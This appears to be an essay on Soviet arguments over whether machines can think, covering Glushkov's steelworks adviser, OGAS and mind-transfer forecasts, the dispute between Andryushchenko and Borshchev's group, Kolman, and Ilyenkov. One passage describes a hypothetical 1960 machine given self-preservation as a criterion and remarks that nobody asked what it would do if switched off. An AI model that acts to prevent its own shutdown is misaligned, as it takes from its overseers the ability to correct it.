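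Pikhorovich and Samarsky present this as a refusal to side with either the "cyber-optimists", who promised that machines would do everything for people, or the "cyber-pessimists", who frightened people with talk of a robot revolt. They admire the position but not the theory of mind behind it. In their view, thinking belongs to human practice as a whole, and it was naive of Glushkov to look for it in a single brain. They argue that he made up for this by including practice in his definition of thinking, through the aim of automating mental work. That reading is generous, because the passage they quote describes what cybernetics does with a model of thinking and does not define thinking.

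### The adviser at the steelworks

Glushkov's institute had by then tested what a machine could add to a skilled worker. Glushkov describes one of the tests in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, which his daughter recorded in hospital in January 1982, in the last weeks of his life. It took place at a steelworks in Dneprodzerzhinsk, where a converter burned the carbon out of molten iron in 12 to 14 minutes. Rail steel needed 0.3 per cent carbon. If the carbon fell to 0.29 per cent, the steel was fit only for bedsteads, so operators stopped early, at about 0.35, and waited 30 to 40 minutes for a laboratory analysis before blowing air through the metal again. Sometimes they had to do this a third time.

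The institute sent readings from the converter over a telegraph line to its computer in Kiev, which worked out what the operator should do next and sent back advice. The institute set up similar systems at other plants and then arranged contests. For three days the best operators ran production unaided, and for another three days any operators who wanted the computer's help took over. Glushkov said the operators with the computer did much better everywhere. Output rose by 4 per cent in soda production and by 10 to 12 per cent in metallurgy.

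These contests were evidence that an ordinary worker with a machine could beat an expert without one, though the account rests on Glushkov's memory some twenty years later, and he did not say how many contests there were. They did not show what the machine could do alone, because the operator still turned the controls. Glushkov explained that no plant director would let a machine he did not understand run an expensive converter, because somebody would have to answer for it if the steel froze inside. The converter would then have to be blown up, at a cost of tens of millions of rubles. The operator therefore kept the final say because of psychology and liability, and Glushkov said he had planned it this way only "in the beginning".

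Glushkov pursued machine intelligence gradually. He thought a long-term aim was worth taking up only if one could divide it into stages, each useful in itself. The MIR computers of the 1960s came out of such a programme. They were small machines that engineers could operate themselves, and they could rearrange algebraic expressions and find integrals symbolically as well as numerically. Revich, who worked on them for years, remembers them as splendid personal computers but knows of no practical demand for their ability to do algebra.

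### What Glushkov would have handed to machines

The largest task Glushkov proposed to automate was planning the Soviet economy. Others had thought of this before him. In 1959 Kitov, whom Flores names as the main author of the 1955 defence of cybernetics, sent the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev a plan for a single network of computing centres to serve both the economy and the armed forces. Kitov began a second letter by criticising the Ministry of Defence, and he lost his post there and his Party membership. Glushkov then led a group, which included Kitov, that completed a new design in 1964. It would have linked about a hundred large computing centres to some 20,000 smaller ones in factories and offices. The project was later called OGAS, from the Russian for a nationwide automated system of management.

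*Glushkov and His Ideas* (Pikhorovich, 2022) summarises a book of interviews from the 1970s in which Glushkov explained why he thought it necessary. He said humanity had met two "information barriers", points at which the work of management outgrew the means of doing it. The first came when the clan economy broke up and life became too complicated for anyone to take in at a glance. People got past it by inventing money and trade, as well as hierarchies of superiors and subordinates. The second began to appear in the 1930s, when these inventions were no longer enough.

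He supported this with a calculation. Managing the Soviet economy properly took about 10^14 mathematical operations a year in the 1930s and about 10^16 by the mid-1970s. One person working without machines can do about a million a year, or roughly one every seven seconds of working time. So in the mid-1970s the work would have taken ten billion people (10^16 / 10^6), when the world had about four billion. Even in the 1930s it would have taken a hundred million.

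Machines would therefore have to outdo everyone on Earth put together at this mental task. Glushkov could say this and still deny that machines were cleverer than humanity, because he counted them as part of humanity's mind. Pikhorovich similarly describes Glushkov's idea of the computer as something that strengthens the brain, as a hammer strengthens the hand or a microscope the eye.

Computers were soon fast enough for this much arithmetic. In 1987 a Soviet factory took over production of the ES-1766, a system based on a design principle of Glushkov's that nominally ran at more than a billion operations a second. At that speed, 10^16 operations take less than four months. The argument's weaker claim is that the operations were needed. Money had got people past the earlier barrier because a buyer who knows the price of steel does not have to calculate how much of it the whole country needs.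 Glushkov's main opponents in the 1960s were economists who wanted to rely on prices again, by judging enterprises on their sales and profits. He replied that prices could no longer replace these calculations, but nobody ever built OGAS in full, so neither side could test this.

The economists' proposal was also cheaper. Glushkov estimated that OGAS would cost twenty billion rubles over fifteen years, and told Alexei Kosygin, who became prime minister in 1964, that it would be harder to organise than the nuclear and space programmes combined. He complained that the economists were offering a reform that would cost no more than the paper for the decree. The government chose the reform in 1965 and let Glushkov build separate systems for single factories and ministries. The government was not hostile to thinking machines in general, and the CIA (1964) concluded from Soviet publications that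 it and the Party were giving substantial support to research on the theory of artificial intelligence.

Some people thought that Glushkov wanted to automate the leaders as well. He recalled a *Washington Post* article, "The punch card runs the Kremlin", which reported that he proposed to replace them with computers. Revich writes that Soviet officials took this seriously. Some of Glushkov's opponents argued that the Party did not need optimisation methods because it had its own methods, such as calling a conference of outstanding workers and asking them.

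Glushkov himself described it differently, saying that with OGAS in place "we will easily grasp the entire economy at a single glance", as a household living off its own land once could. Machines would collect the reports and work out the consequences of different plans, and people would look at the results and decide.

It is harder to say how much they would have decided. An example from the memoirs shows how Glushkov liked to organise work. His deputies had spent six months trying to agree on how to divide the institute's rooms. He told them to have a clerk keep a file of the rooms, have the chief engineer fix how much space each kind of equipment needed, settle which work had priority, and calculate everyone's share from that. Each week a computer would pick rooms at random for inspectors to visit, and anyone whose room stood empty would lose space at the next division. After that the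 deputy director "only has to sign the document". People still chose the priorities, but the rest followed "almost automatically". The person signing a plan that took 10^16 operations to produce could not have checked the calculations.

### Moving a mind into a machine

Glushkov made his boldest claim in a 1975 interview with the journalist G. Maksimovich for a science-fiction anthology. Most of the interview is about the information network of the future. Families would have consoles at home that could show any book in the Lenin Library within seconds, and recorded lectures that could answer questions. Once connected, computers could learn from their own experience and also use all the knowledge that people had gathered, which no individual could do.

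Glushkov then turned to the human self. He said scientists were seriously discussing a helmet that would pick up the brain's electrical impulses and feed them into a computer. The impulses would first need translating, because the brain most likely works in a "non-digital" way. Kolmogorov, by contrast, thought that separate steps played the leading part in the brain. Glushkov did not regard a non-digital brain as a barrier, because if a translation existed, a machine could receive a person's whole process of thought however the brain worked.

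Glushkov then asked what a person is. The body changes all the time, so he looked to thoughts and memories. He imagined a man so disfigured in an accident that his own family hardly recognise him. Once the man speaks and recalls something they all know, his appearance stops mattering. Glushkov also imagined a man who loses his mind through illness and looks the same as before, but seems like a different person to anyone who talks to him.

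Glushkov admitted that nobody knew whether self-awareness is inherited or whether each person acquires it by learning about the world and other people. He asked the reader to assume that it is acquired, and therefore made of information that can pass through the wires with everything else a person has learned. He thought that a complete union of brain and computer might be possible by about 2020. Near the end of the transfer, he said, he would begin to feel that he was both himself and the machine. After someone disconnected the wires, he would look at his own body through the computer's eyes as something foreign. When the computer grew old, it could transfer the self to a newer one in the same way, making the self "practically immortal".

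No such union had happened by the end of 2020, so Glushkov had made the kind of failed forecast he was proud of avoiding. His reasoning also has a gap, because copying information leaves the original in place. When the wires are removed, the brain in the chair still has all its memories, and by Glushkov's own argument it should still feel that it is the same person. There would then be two selves, and he did not explain why the one in the computer should be the continuation. His example of the two patients shows how other people recognise a person, but a good copy could pass that test without being that person. He may have sensed the difficulty, since he said that "to some degree" you yourself would move into the new shell.

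Revich finds these pages closer to science fiction than to science, and thinks the American philosopher John Searle practically settled the question of machine minds in 1980. Searle imagined someone who produces faultless answers in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. His example is a reason to doubt that a self would survive in Glushkov's computer, but not to doubt Glushkov's other expectations, because it assumes that the answers are good. Revich adds that most research centres then practically gave up trying to model human thought in full, which no longer describes the field fairly.

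The interview departs from Glushkov's 1963 position more than he acknowledged. In "Thinking and Cybernetics", machines are tools, and people choose the general goals. If a person can live on inside a computer, some machines will also be people, and the rule no longer determines who may choose the goals. In *Fundamentals of Paperless Informatics*, the last book published in his lifetime, Glushkov returned to more practical forecasts. He predicted that everyone would carry an "electronic notebook", a flat screen with a small radio transmitter that could call up any text or picture from anywhere on Earth.

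### How far other mathematicians and engineers went

The 1955 article by Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov that had drawn Glushkov into cybernetics was much more cautious than he became. Lyapunov, in particular, credited a machine's apparent creativity to its programmer. Glushkov's argument about the collective mind is similar, but he credited humanity rather than any one programmer. He could therefore admit that a machine had outdone its programmer when it did something the programmer could not have done or foreseen. Lyapunov would have to find that achievement somewhere in the program.

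In Kiev, Sergei Lebedev designed the first Soviet computer, and Ekaterina Shkabara worked on it with him. According to Glushkov, the two wrote an article during the campaign against cybernetics arguing that designers knew what a machine could and could not do, and that Western claims about its powers were nonsense. Glushkov is not an impartial source, because he had forced Shkabara out of his institute. He also says that she later became a zealous supporter of cybernetics and believed a machine could achieve artificial intelligence if its logic had a "maybe" as well as a "yes" and a "no". Shkabara wrote that Glushkov had a gift for convincing listeners of the most incredible things.

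Berg, Kolman and the writer Viktor Pekelis set out the official alternative in their foreword to the 1968 collection. They list impressive things that machines did or might do, such as writing their own programs, finding a shorter method than the one they were given, refusing a badly stated problem, or even building improved copies of themselves. But they insist that machines do these things only because people designed them for a purpose. They add that "intelligence" is a relative term that makes sense only for members of a society, so a machine could not have more of it than a person, however well it performed.

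Glushkov agreed with Berg, Kolman and Pekelis that machines were tools in society, but he did not use this to decide what a machine could do. They went on to say that if science ever created artificial organisms with a mental life, there would hardly be grounds for calling them machines. In his lecture, the first article in their own collection, Kolmogorov rejects settling the matter by definition in this way.

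## The dialectical-materialist objection that machines belong to a lower form of matter

Some Soviet philosophers argued that machines were mere tools, however one defined "machine", because thinking belongs to a high form of motion of matter and machines work by the laws of a lower one. They held that no improvement to a machine could change this. M. N. Andryushchenko defended this view in 1959 in *Filosofskie nauki* (Philosophical Sciences). V. B. Borshchev, V. V. Il'in and F. Z. Rokhlin, who were also materialists, answered that the official philosophy allowed for a thinking machine. The journal printed their objections with her reply in 1960, and a US government agency translated both as *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics* (Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in, 1961).

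### What a living thing has at stake

Andryushchenko expected the results machines produced to increasingly resemble human results. She knew about the Perceptron, an American machine that learned to recognise patterns, and agreed that self-organising machines could find solutions their designers had not foreseen. She dropped the old charge of idealism and wrote instead that saying a machine thinks is a vulgar kind of materialism, which reduces the highest form of motion to physics.

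Her objection concerned the purpose of the behaviour. A cybernetic toy can "learn" to steer round an obstacle, much as an animal does. The animal does it because collisions hurt, and pain helps it survive. The toy does it because its builder made it that way, and he could equally well have made it run into the obstacle for ever. The toy therefore models a conditioned reflex but does not have one.

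She traced this difference to metabolism. A living body takes in matter, turns it into its own substance and gets rid of the remains. If this exchange stops even briefly, the body starts to break down and cannot recover. In her account, an organism's needs come from this dependence, and so does everything mental: first irritability, then sensation and, once people live in society, theoretical thought. A computer does not depend on such an exchange. Computers stand switched off at industrial exhibitions, and isolation, which kills an organism, is the best way to preserve them.

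Two Soviet books on cybernetics had suggested ways round this. In *Signal*, Igor Poletaev compared metabolism to replacing worn-out units and valves. Andryushchenko called the comparison frivolous, because a body changes the chemical composition of what it absorbs. L. Teplov imagined artificial insects with solar-charged batteries, which crawl towards the light when they need power and into the shade when they are full. Andryushchenko granted that these insects seem to have needs, but argued that one cut off from its surroundings would keep its structure indefinitely and start up again once recharged.

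### The charge of geocentricity

Borshchev and colleagues first answered the two standard accusations, idealism and mechanism. They could not see what was idealist about saying that a machine might think, since a machine is a material object. They also rejected the charge of mechanism, arguing that life arose from lifeless matter as its organisation became more complex, and that nobody accuses a chemist who tries to create life of reducing biology to chemistry. They asked why greater complexity in a machine could not likewise produce a new quality "analogous to thinking".

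They expected the objection that consciousness grew out of life and not directly out of lifeless matter. They accepted that this was true on Earth, but said that to conclude that life is the only possible basis for consciousness was "geocentricity", which Engels had harshly criticized. In an age of space flight, they argued, people should be ready to meet minds based on some other form of motion. Engels's writing supports their argument less than they implied. In the notes published as *Dialectics of Nature*, he called the geocentric standpoint in astronomy narrow-minded, but added that physics, chemistry and biology could only be geocentric for us and lost nothing by it.

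Andryushchenko had also written that a machine "has no aim, no needs, and no criteria". Her critics replied that this described the machines of the day, which followed more or less rigid programs. They imagined a machine that would work as follows:

1. People give it a general algorithm, which contains some criteria for judging between courses of action.
2. Artificial sense organs supply information about the outside world, and its memory holds the knowledge that humanity has gathered, written in a formal language. (For the language, they cited work by Vladimir Uspensky, who later took notes at Kolmogorov's lecture.)
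3. From all this, the machine works out several possible programs for its own behaviour.
4. It picks the best of them by the stored criteria and carries it out.

As an example of a criterion, they proposed that the machine should preserve its own structure, but nobody in the exchange asked what such a machine would do if people tried to switch it off. They said choosing a program could count as setting a goal, and carrying it out as pursuing the goal.

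Andryushchenko's toy is still a difficulty for this machine. Whoever stored the criterion of self-preservation could have stored one of self-destruction instead, whereas an animal species that sought out injury would die out. She had therefore found a real difference between an organism's goals and this machine's, but it lies in how the goals arose and what happens to a system without them, not in the kind of matter. If machines had to find their own power and repair themselves, and people copied only those that managed it, the machines would be under much the same pressure as animals. Kolmogorov explained the purposes of living things in this way in his lecture the following year.

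### When more becomes different

Both sides relied on the law of quantity and quality. Andryushchenko replied to her critics that "not every quantitative change leads to radical qualitative changes". She argued that adding valves and block diagrams would leave a machine within the physical form of motion. She thought the word "complexity" misled her critics, because a construction can become far more complicated without reaching a higher level.

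Andryushchenko was right about the law. Adding water to a lake only makes a bigger lake, and the law gives no way to predict which additions will produce something new. Nobody could use it to prove that a complex enough machine would think. But Borshchev and colleagues claimed only that such a machine was possible, and nobody could use the law to disprove that either. Andryushchenko believed that organisms had risen above chemistry even though they are made of chemicals, so she needed a reason why valves could not do the same. Her reason was that valves have no metabolism.

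Andryushchenko overstated the contrast between the idle computer and the isolated organism. Dried seeds and bacterial spores can survive for years with almost no exchange of matter and then revive, much like Teplov's insects. The larger gap in her argument is the step from metabolism to thought. She herself said that even highly developed organic life does not always lead to thinking. Her evidence that thinking needs metabolism was that everything mental on Earth is connected with organic matter, an inference her critics called geocentric. She also wrote that there was no scientific evidence that a thinking being could be created directly from inorganic material. That was fair in 1960, but it did not show that creating one was impossible.

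Her best argument against judging by results was that a bee builds its comb to get the largest cell from the least wax, yet nobody concludes that bees think. She quoted Marx, who wrote in *Capital* that the worst architect differs from the best bee because he has already built the cell in his head. Similar results can have different causes, so one impressive performance proves little. But the machine her critics described drafts several plans and compares them before it acts, so by Marx's test it looks more like the architect than the bee.

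The biologist K. Trincher started from the same contrast between machine and organism but reached a different conclusion about thought. In an article in Berg and colleagues' 1968 collection, he noted that a machine can stand idle without losing its structure, whereas an organism at its working temperature must keep repairing itself or perish. He called metabolism the basic function of life and all the others "derivative". He argued that machines could never reproduce metabolism but could imitate the derivative functions, including intellectual activity, to any desired accuracy.

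Trincher's proof that machines cannot metabolize fails. He believed metabolism contradicts the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder increases, because a closed community of plants and animals maintains itself and even becomes more complex. But the law forbids a fall in disorder only where no energy gets in or out, and life on Earth takes in sunlight and gives off heat. His theory also led him away from Engels. He thought the non-living matter known today could not have produced life, so he supposed that living and non-living matter had both come from some earlier kind of matter billions of years ago.

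Lenin's writings did not settle the question any more than Engels's did. Andryushchenko quoted Lenin's remark that sensation, in its clearly expressed form, is connected only with the higher forms of matter. But Lenin went on to say that one could suppose the foundations of matter to have some capacity akin to sensation. Tondl took up this idea and suggested that information theory could help study the different degrees of such a capacity. He also agreed with Andryushchenko's critics that the other side was parochial. He wrote that it was as unscientific to set unlimited human powers against the limited powers of machines as it had been to believe in geocentrism.

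### Kolman's sense of measure

The replies to Kolmogorov repeated the same arguments. Ernest Kolman titled his "Once More on a Sense of Measure", which the American translator rendered as a "sense of size". The Russian phrase means a sense of proportion, but *mera*, "measure", is also the dialectical term for the range within which a thing can change in quantity and stay what it is. Kolman probably intended both meanings. According to the heading above his article, a machine cannot live and mould cannot think, a reference to Kolmogorov's thin layer of mould on the rocks.

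Kolman had defended cybernetics when doing so took some courage, and he still defended it against philosophers who refused to learn about it. But he now thought its supporters were greatly exaggerating its scope. Some described every interaction in nature as feedback, and some called Marx the first cyberneticist. In his view, Kolmogorov was repeating La Mettrie's mistake, because lower forms of motion survive in higher ones only in a subordinate role.

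Kolman then agreed with the complaint that some opponents won the argument by defining "machine" too narrowly. But he thought stretching the definition was no better, since one could also prove that dogs and chairs are the same because both have four legs, or call the universe a clock and then ask who the watchmaker was. He also quoted Kolmogorov's 1958 encyclopedia article against him. It had ended by saying that even the most complex machines perform only auxiliary operations, for purposes that people have set. Kolman said this was still true, even of machines that wrote their own programs or proposed scientific hypotheses.

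Kolman conceded more than he seems to have noticed. He accepted Kolmogorov's point that Engels's definition of life had become too narrow. He wrote that life should be defined by its functions, such as growth, reproduction and above all the self-regulated exchange of matter and energy with the surroundings. He could imagine highly organised beings based on silicon instead of carbon, or even liquid ones, which would develop their own technology and, through a kind of labour, a very high capacity to reflect the world. Here he came close to accepting the charge of geocentricity. Yet he insisted that a machine which modelled all the functions of life would still not be alive. Since he had defined life by its functions and allowed that a silicon creature from another planet could be alive, he needed a further reason to exclude a manufactured silicon device.

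Kolman argued from history that people are a product of natural evolution and machines a product of social labour, on a completely different scale of time. This position is coherent, but it makes a system's origin decisive, whereas Andryushchenko had relied on the laws by which a system works. It would also exclude a machine that copied a human being exactly. Kolman hesitated on that point. He said that much of what the brain does cannot be described formally, and so cannot be passed to a machine. He then allowed that scientists might one day describe even emotion and will, and asked only that everyone treat this as a hypothesis "far from reality".

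Kolman was firmer in rejecting the idea that mould could think. He said that crediting creatures wholly unlike us with thoughts and feelings like ours was no better founded than believing that opposite electric charges are in love, and that anyone who reasoned this way would end up giving a soul to all of nature. But Kolmogorov had asked how anyone could tell whether an unfamiliar being thinks. He had not claimed that mould does, and Kolman's joke about electric charges does not help answer his question.

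### Wheels instead of legs

Ivan Artobolevsky, an academician who worked on the theory of machines, and the engineer Aron Kobrinsky answered Kolmogorov in the February 1962 issue of *Tekhnika – molodezhi*. Before discussing whether people could build a full-fledged living being, they defined one by describing its life. At one year old it cries for no clear reason and soils its clothes. At fifteen it gets both good and bad marks, takes an interest in poetry and sometimes washes its neck without being told. At thirty it drives tractors or designs satellites, and eventually it dies. They would accept an artificial being as full-fledged if it could live such a life among people, with the same rights as everyone else.

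The definition was partly a joke, and it excludes dogs as well as the alien beings that interested Kolmogorov most. Their engineering argument was more serious. It concerned a computer that controls a machine tool. The computer can calculate the shape of a part to any number of decimal places, but the tool can use only the first one or two decimal places of a millimetre, because metal bends, warms up and wears. To gain one more place, and work to a thousandth of a millimetre, the computer would have to redesign the tool. It would need to know the theory of elasticity, chemistry and heat treatment, and be as inventive as a team of talented engineers.

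Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky also made fun of Kolmogorov's account of how a mathematician thinks. He had said that a wish to study some problem "apparently" comes first, followed by an approximate idea of the result "from an unknown source". They used the same phrases to describe an invention of their own, a tablet that would replace all food, and then proposed to start work at once on the machine to manufacture it. They said nobody could design a thinking machine until somebody replaced each "apparently" and "somehow" with a specification. Kolmogorov himself had complained about how little cybernetics had achieved, so they disagreed with him less than their tone suggests.

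Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky's most original claim was that progress would widen the gap between people and machines. An aircraft does not fly like a bird, and a dough mixer does not knead like a baker. Early locomotives built with legs failed, and engineers succeeded when they switched to wheels. The two men expected thinking to follow the same course. As people understood themselves better and put more of this knowledge into automata, they would be able to say more precisely how automata differed from them, and these differences would become more essential. Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky called this the dialectic of cybernetics.

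This objection does little to refute Kolmogorov. The two men wrote that they did not doubt that "thinking" automata (the quotation marks are theirs) would be created. They expected a mechanism of a different design to perform the functions of thought far better than the human one, just as wheels are better than legs for travelling along a railway. Kolmogorov had also said that an artificial mind might be quite unlike a human one. They and Kolmogorov disagreed about whether the word "thinking" should apply to the result or to the way a system reaches it.

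Tondl found Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky's argument very persuasive, and added that a model that takes on more functions needs more parts, and these bring new properties that the living original never had. But he pointed out at the time that "property" can refer to what a thing does or to what it is made of. When surgeons say that an artificial kidney has the same properties as a natural one, they mean that it can do the kidney's work during an operation with little risk, whatever its shape. Kolmogorov had meant functional properties, while Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky meant the material and the process, so neither side refuted the other. Tondl did not think one could always ignore the material. He also doubted that the gap between model and original had to grow, because future engineers might build with biochemical parts and so come closer to nature again.

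Later machines have confirmed only part of the forecast. Computers play chess and do arithmetic in ways that no person does. But the programs that now write fluent prose are networks of simple units, originally modeled on nerve cells, and they learn from human writing. In these respects they are closer to people than the logical programs of 1962 were, although they learn from billions of pages of text, which is not how children learn to speak.

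### Intelligence inside society

Berg and Kolman twice tried to organize the dispute in print. They first edited an anthology, *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics* (Berg and Kolman, 1963). Five years later, with Pekelis, they published *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected*, which opens with Kolmogorov's lecture and then prints the replies. The editors openly took a side, writing that nobody could yet prove that an artificial thinking being was possible and citing Marx's remark that humanity sets itself only problems it can solve. Marx, however, was writing about social revolutions, and people had been asking about thinking machines for some time.

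Berg and colleagues were more careful about predicting what machines would fail to do. They recalled that the French physician Paul Cossa had declared in 1955 that a machine could not learn or pass from the concrete to the abstract, and said that most of his claims no longer held. They based their own limit on machines on the role of society, arguing that consciousness needs information from both nature and other people. People who work together have to communicate, so they create languages and other systems of signs, and thought arises from this exchange. Berg and colleagues therefore reserved the word "intelligence" for members of a society.

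The science-fiction writer Sever Gansovsky developed the point in the same collection. He wrote that to be a person, one needs four biographies: the evolution of the species, the growth of one's body, the history of a culture and a social life. A machine loaded with *War and Peace* would instantly supply the line that follows any other, but a reader cares about Natasha Rostova because he has had dreams like hers. To understand people in this way, a machine would need to have family and friends, and to enjoy breathing fresh air. Gansovsky thought the question would change completely if people built a biological robot that resembled them in every way.

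This argument has almost nothing to do with the forms of motion of matter. It explains why a machine alone in a laboratory might lack human intelligence, whatever its parts, but the editors gave no reason why a machine could never become a member of society. Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky, despite their scorn, had said that to do so it would have to live, work and think among people from birth to death, with equal rights. Soon after the editors, Evald Ilyenkov made a different Marxist argument, that thought exists only in social life.

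## Ilyenkov's argument that thinking is a social activity

Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979) argued that a person thinks by taking part in a culture, using tools, words and customs that other people have made. The brain is only one of the organs this takes, so in his view even a perfect copy of a brain would not think by itself. He thought both sides in these disputes were wrong to focus on whether valves could do what nerve cells do, since nerve cells do not think either.

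Ilyenkov fought as an artillery lieutenant in the Second World War and visited Hegel's grave when he reached Berlin. In 1954 he and Valentin Korovikov, both junior lecturers at Moscow University, wrote a set of theses on what philosophy is. The official view was that philosophy is the science of the most general laws of nature. Jacobs (2024) explains in Filosofia's *Ilyenkov, Evald* that the two men wanted it to study the categories, laws and history of scientific thought instead. Their opponents accused them of Hegelian idealism, and Ilyenkov lost his teaching post the next year. The International Friends of Ilyenkov, who publish his texts, believe the pair survived only because Khrushchev's 1956 speech against Stalin drew attention away from the affair.

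The theses help to explain why Ilyenkov's case against thinking machines differed from the orthodox one. A philosopher who studies the general laws of nature will ask which level of matter a machine belongs to, as Andryushchenko did. Ilyenkov instead asked what people do when they think, so his argument hardly relied on metabolism or protein.

### Where the ideal exists

Ilyenkov built his philosophy on the concept of the ideal. Maidansky writes in *Ascent Toward the Ideal* (2010) that Ilyenkov regarded it as the only real object of philosophy. In an essay in *Problems of Dialectical Materialism* (1977), Ilyenkov argued against the common use of the word for whatever exists in somebody's mind, such as an image or a thought, though he admitted that this seems the only reasonable usage "at first sight".

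One of Ilyenkov's examples was price. Marx wrote in *Capital* that the price of a commodity is an ideal form, distinct from its physical form. The standard Russian translation called it a form "existing only in notion". Maidansky (2014), in *Reality of the Ideal*, describes how Ilyenkov corrected the translator, arguing that Marx meant a real economic relation between goods, not an idea in the owner's head. Price exists in the activity of buying and selling, so a chemist could not find the price of a coat by analysing the wool, and a customer who imagines a lower price still has to pay the one on the label.

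Jacobs gives another of Ilyenkov's examples, a potter shaping a jar. The jar's form is in neither the lump of clay nor the potter's body. It comes into being as hands and tools work the clay. Ilyenkov called it absurd for any materialist to speak of something ideal where no thinking individual is involved, so he did not mean that jars and coats have thoughts of their own.

### From the ideal to the brain

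Ilyenkov applied this to machines in "Machine and Man, Cybernetics and Philosophy", which he wrote with Alexander Arsenyev and Vasily Davydov for a conference in April 1965 and published in 1966. Spivakov (2021), in *Intelligent Mold, Sprawled on the Rocks of Distant Planets*, quotes its main passages. Together with Ilyenkov's other writings, they give an argument in five steps:

1. Words, numbers, prices and rules exist in what people do with things that people have made.
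2. Nobody is born knowing them. Children learn them from other people by using spoons, tools and language, and this turns the brain into an organ of thinking. (Ilyenkov later took the education of deafblind students as evidence for this.)
3. What thinks is therefore a person acting in a culture. The three authors called thinking an "individually performed function" of a "body of civilisation" common to all people.
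4. A brain cut off from that body does not think, whether it grew in a skull or came out of a laboratory.
5. Someone who reproduces a brain has therefore not reproduced thought.

They wrote that an artificial brain on its own thinks no more than a telegraph pole does, or than mould spread over the rocks of distant planets. The mould example evidently came from Kolmogorov. Their claim applies equally to a natural brain on its own, so the argument does not depend on any special property of living matter.

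Ilyenkov's argument is strongest against the claim that a newly built brain, which has learned nothing, could think. An exact copy of an adult's brain is a harder case because it would contain everything the adult had learned. A prisoner in solitary confinement goes on thinking in a language that other people made, and the copy would have the same language. Ilyenkov could answer that the prisoner, unlike the copy, has hands and a past among people. But that past left traces in the prisoner's brain, and an exact copy would include them.

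Glushkov had also counted everything people have made as part of human intelligence, but he still located each person's thinking in their brain. Ilyenkov thought the self was never wholly in the head, which would have ruled out Glushkov's plan to move a self into a computer through wires.

### Thinking through contradictions

Ilyenkov had another reason to doubt that anyone could write thought down as a program. Cyberneticians commonly held that thinking consists of operations and that a machine can perform any exactly specified operation. The 1966 paper argues that real thinking begins when the existing scheme of operations breaks down under a contradiction. The thinker then has to carry out a "complete rebuilding" of the scheme. An engineer who copied the scheme at one moment would not capture the thinker's ability to replace it.

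Ilyenkov's model was Marx's *Capital*, the subject of his 1960 book. In a fair market, people exchange goods of equal value, so nobody should gain by trading. Yet capitalists regularly take more money out of the market than they put in. Both statements seemed true, and earlier economists had tried to explain the conflict away. Marx looked for something in economic life that would account for both, and found labour power, a commodity that creates more value when used than it costs to buy. Ilyenkov, quoted by Jacobs, described a contradiction as the "springboard for a decisive leap forward". He believed that a strictly consistent machine faced with such a contradiction could only jam or discard one of the two statements.

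He turned this into a satire, "The Mystery of the Black Box", which opens *On Idols and Ideals* (1968). Its hero, Adam Adamych, works in a laboratory for building a Thinking Machine Smarter than Man. Inside the machine lives a society of devices, including a brain on spider's legs and a pair of hands without a brain. As *The Philosophical Disability of Reason* (Chukhrov, 2020) retells it, the trouble starts with a thinking ear programmed to keep improving. The ear learns to hear every sound on Earth. Because there is no sound in space, it cannot improve any further, but its program still requires it to.

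The devices worship a Black Box that no contradiction can harm. It gives no answer when presented with two incompatible statements. The devices resolve at a general meeting to think as it does, and this destroys them because the box is empty. This all happens in the last millionth of a second before the machine fails, and the laboratory records the cause as a burnt-out valve.

The title is a joke about method. Cyberneticians called a system a black box when they knew only its inputs and outputs. The black box in the title is silent, and an observer who judged it only by its outputs might mistake that silence for wisdom.

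The satire is weaker as an argument about machines. The ear's problem is a badly written instruction, which a programmer could fix by adding a rule for when to stop. Current language models do not break down when given two incompatible statements, and they can usually point out the conflict. Ilyenkov's claim about rebuilding is more serious, because noticing a contradiction is much easier than finding the equivalent of labour power. But programs that learn also change their inner connections, and his argument does not show that people rebuild their ideas in a way that no program could follow.

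### What someone would have to build

Ilyenkov, Arsenyev and Davydov described two ways to make an artificial mind. The first was to create a machine culture along with the machine. They wrote that giving a single machine a mind equal to a human one would mean creating "a whole machine civilisation" on Earth that competed with the human one. The second was to build a machine that joined human culture as a child does. The machine would need every organ through which a living person takes in that culture, including those that make sexual love possible.

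They thought this second project pointless, since people who can love each other already produce new thinking beings. That is a reason not to attempt it, but it leaves open whether it could be done. Spivakov objects that they expected too close a copy of the body, since complex technology seldom develops by imitating bodies. Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky had made the same point about locomotives with legs. There also seems to be a third route besides the two projects. Language models take in a large part of human culture by training on its writings, without a civilisation of their own or a human body. Ilyenkov might have replied that they handle only what other people's thinking has left behind, because he held that the ideal exists in activity and not in print. That reply is weaker now that such systems also write software and carry out other tasks alongside people.

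Ilyenkov and his co-authors argued that talk of man and machine concealed a relation between people. They said cyberneticians' definitions left out the fact that a machine always works within some society, for somebody and at somebody's expense. The only machine they knew of that fitted the fear of a mechanical revolt was capitalism. In their account, it consisted of millions of smaller machines, had escaped human reason and will, and had become cleverer and more powerful than any individual, who served as a cog in it.

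*On Idols and Ideals* explains how people come to make such a mistake. In the Spanish edition, *De ídolos e ideales*, Ilyenkov begins with religion. He argues that people imagine their own powers as belonging to another being so that they can look at and judge them. This is harmless in art, where the audience knows it is looking in a mirror, but in religion people forget this and worship their own reflection. He evidently thought admirers of cybernetics had forgotten in the same way. In a mailing-list post, Blunden (2019) quotes Ilyenkov calling "the cybernetic-mathematical notion" the newest deity on the altar.

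Even if the fear of machines began as a fear of capitalism, machines might still become dangerous for other reasons. The comparison does give an example of a system that nobody designed as a mind but that still overrides the decisions of the people in it. Naming capitalism was also politically safe. Jacobs reads the 1968 book as an attack on the hope that self-governing technical systems would solve the problems of Soviet socialism.

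### The "Cosmology of the Spirit"

Ilyenkov had earlier given thought a far larger role in "Cosmology of the Spirit", which he wrote in the mid-1950s. He called it a "philosophical-poetic phantasmagoria" and read it aloud to friends for decades, but it was not published until 1988. In it he assumes, following Spinoza, that thought is a necessary attribute of matter, so that matter as a whole is never without it. He also accepts that the universe is running down towards a state in which all energy has spread out evenly and nothing more can happen. If matter can never be without thought, thinking beings must help prevent this.

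His answer was that they would blow themselves up. In his account, humanity at the height of its development releases the energy deep in matter and turns its cooling region of the universe into a cloud of hot vapour. New stars and planets form from the cloud, and in time new thinking beings, who will do the same. The physics does not work, because each explosion would spend energy that the next cycle could not use. Most interpreters have not read the text as physics. Jacobs lists comparisons with Aztec religion and with a sailor climbing the mast of a sinking ship. Fedotova, in *Culture, Energy and Evolution of the Universe*, sees in it an early form of the modern study of evolution on a cosmic scale.

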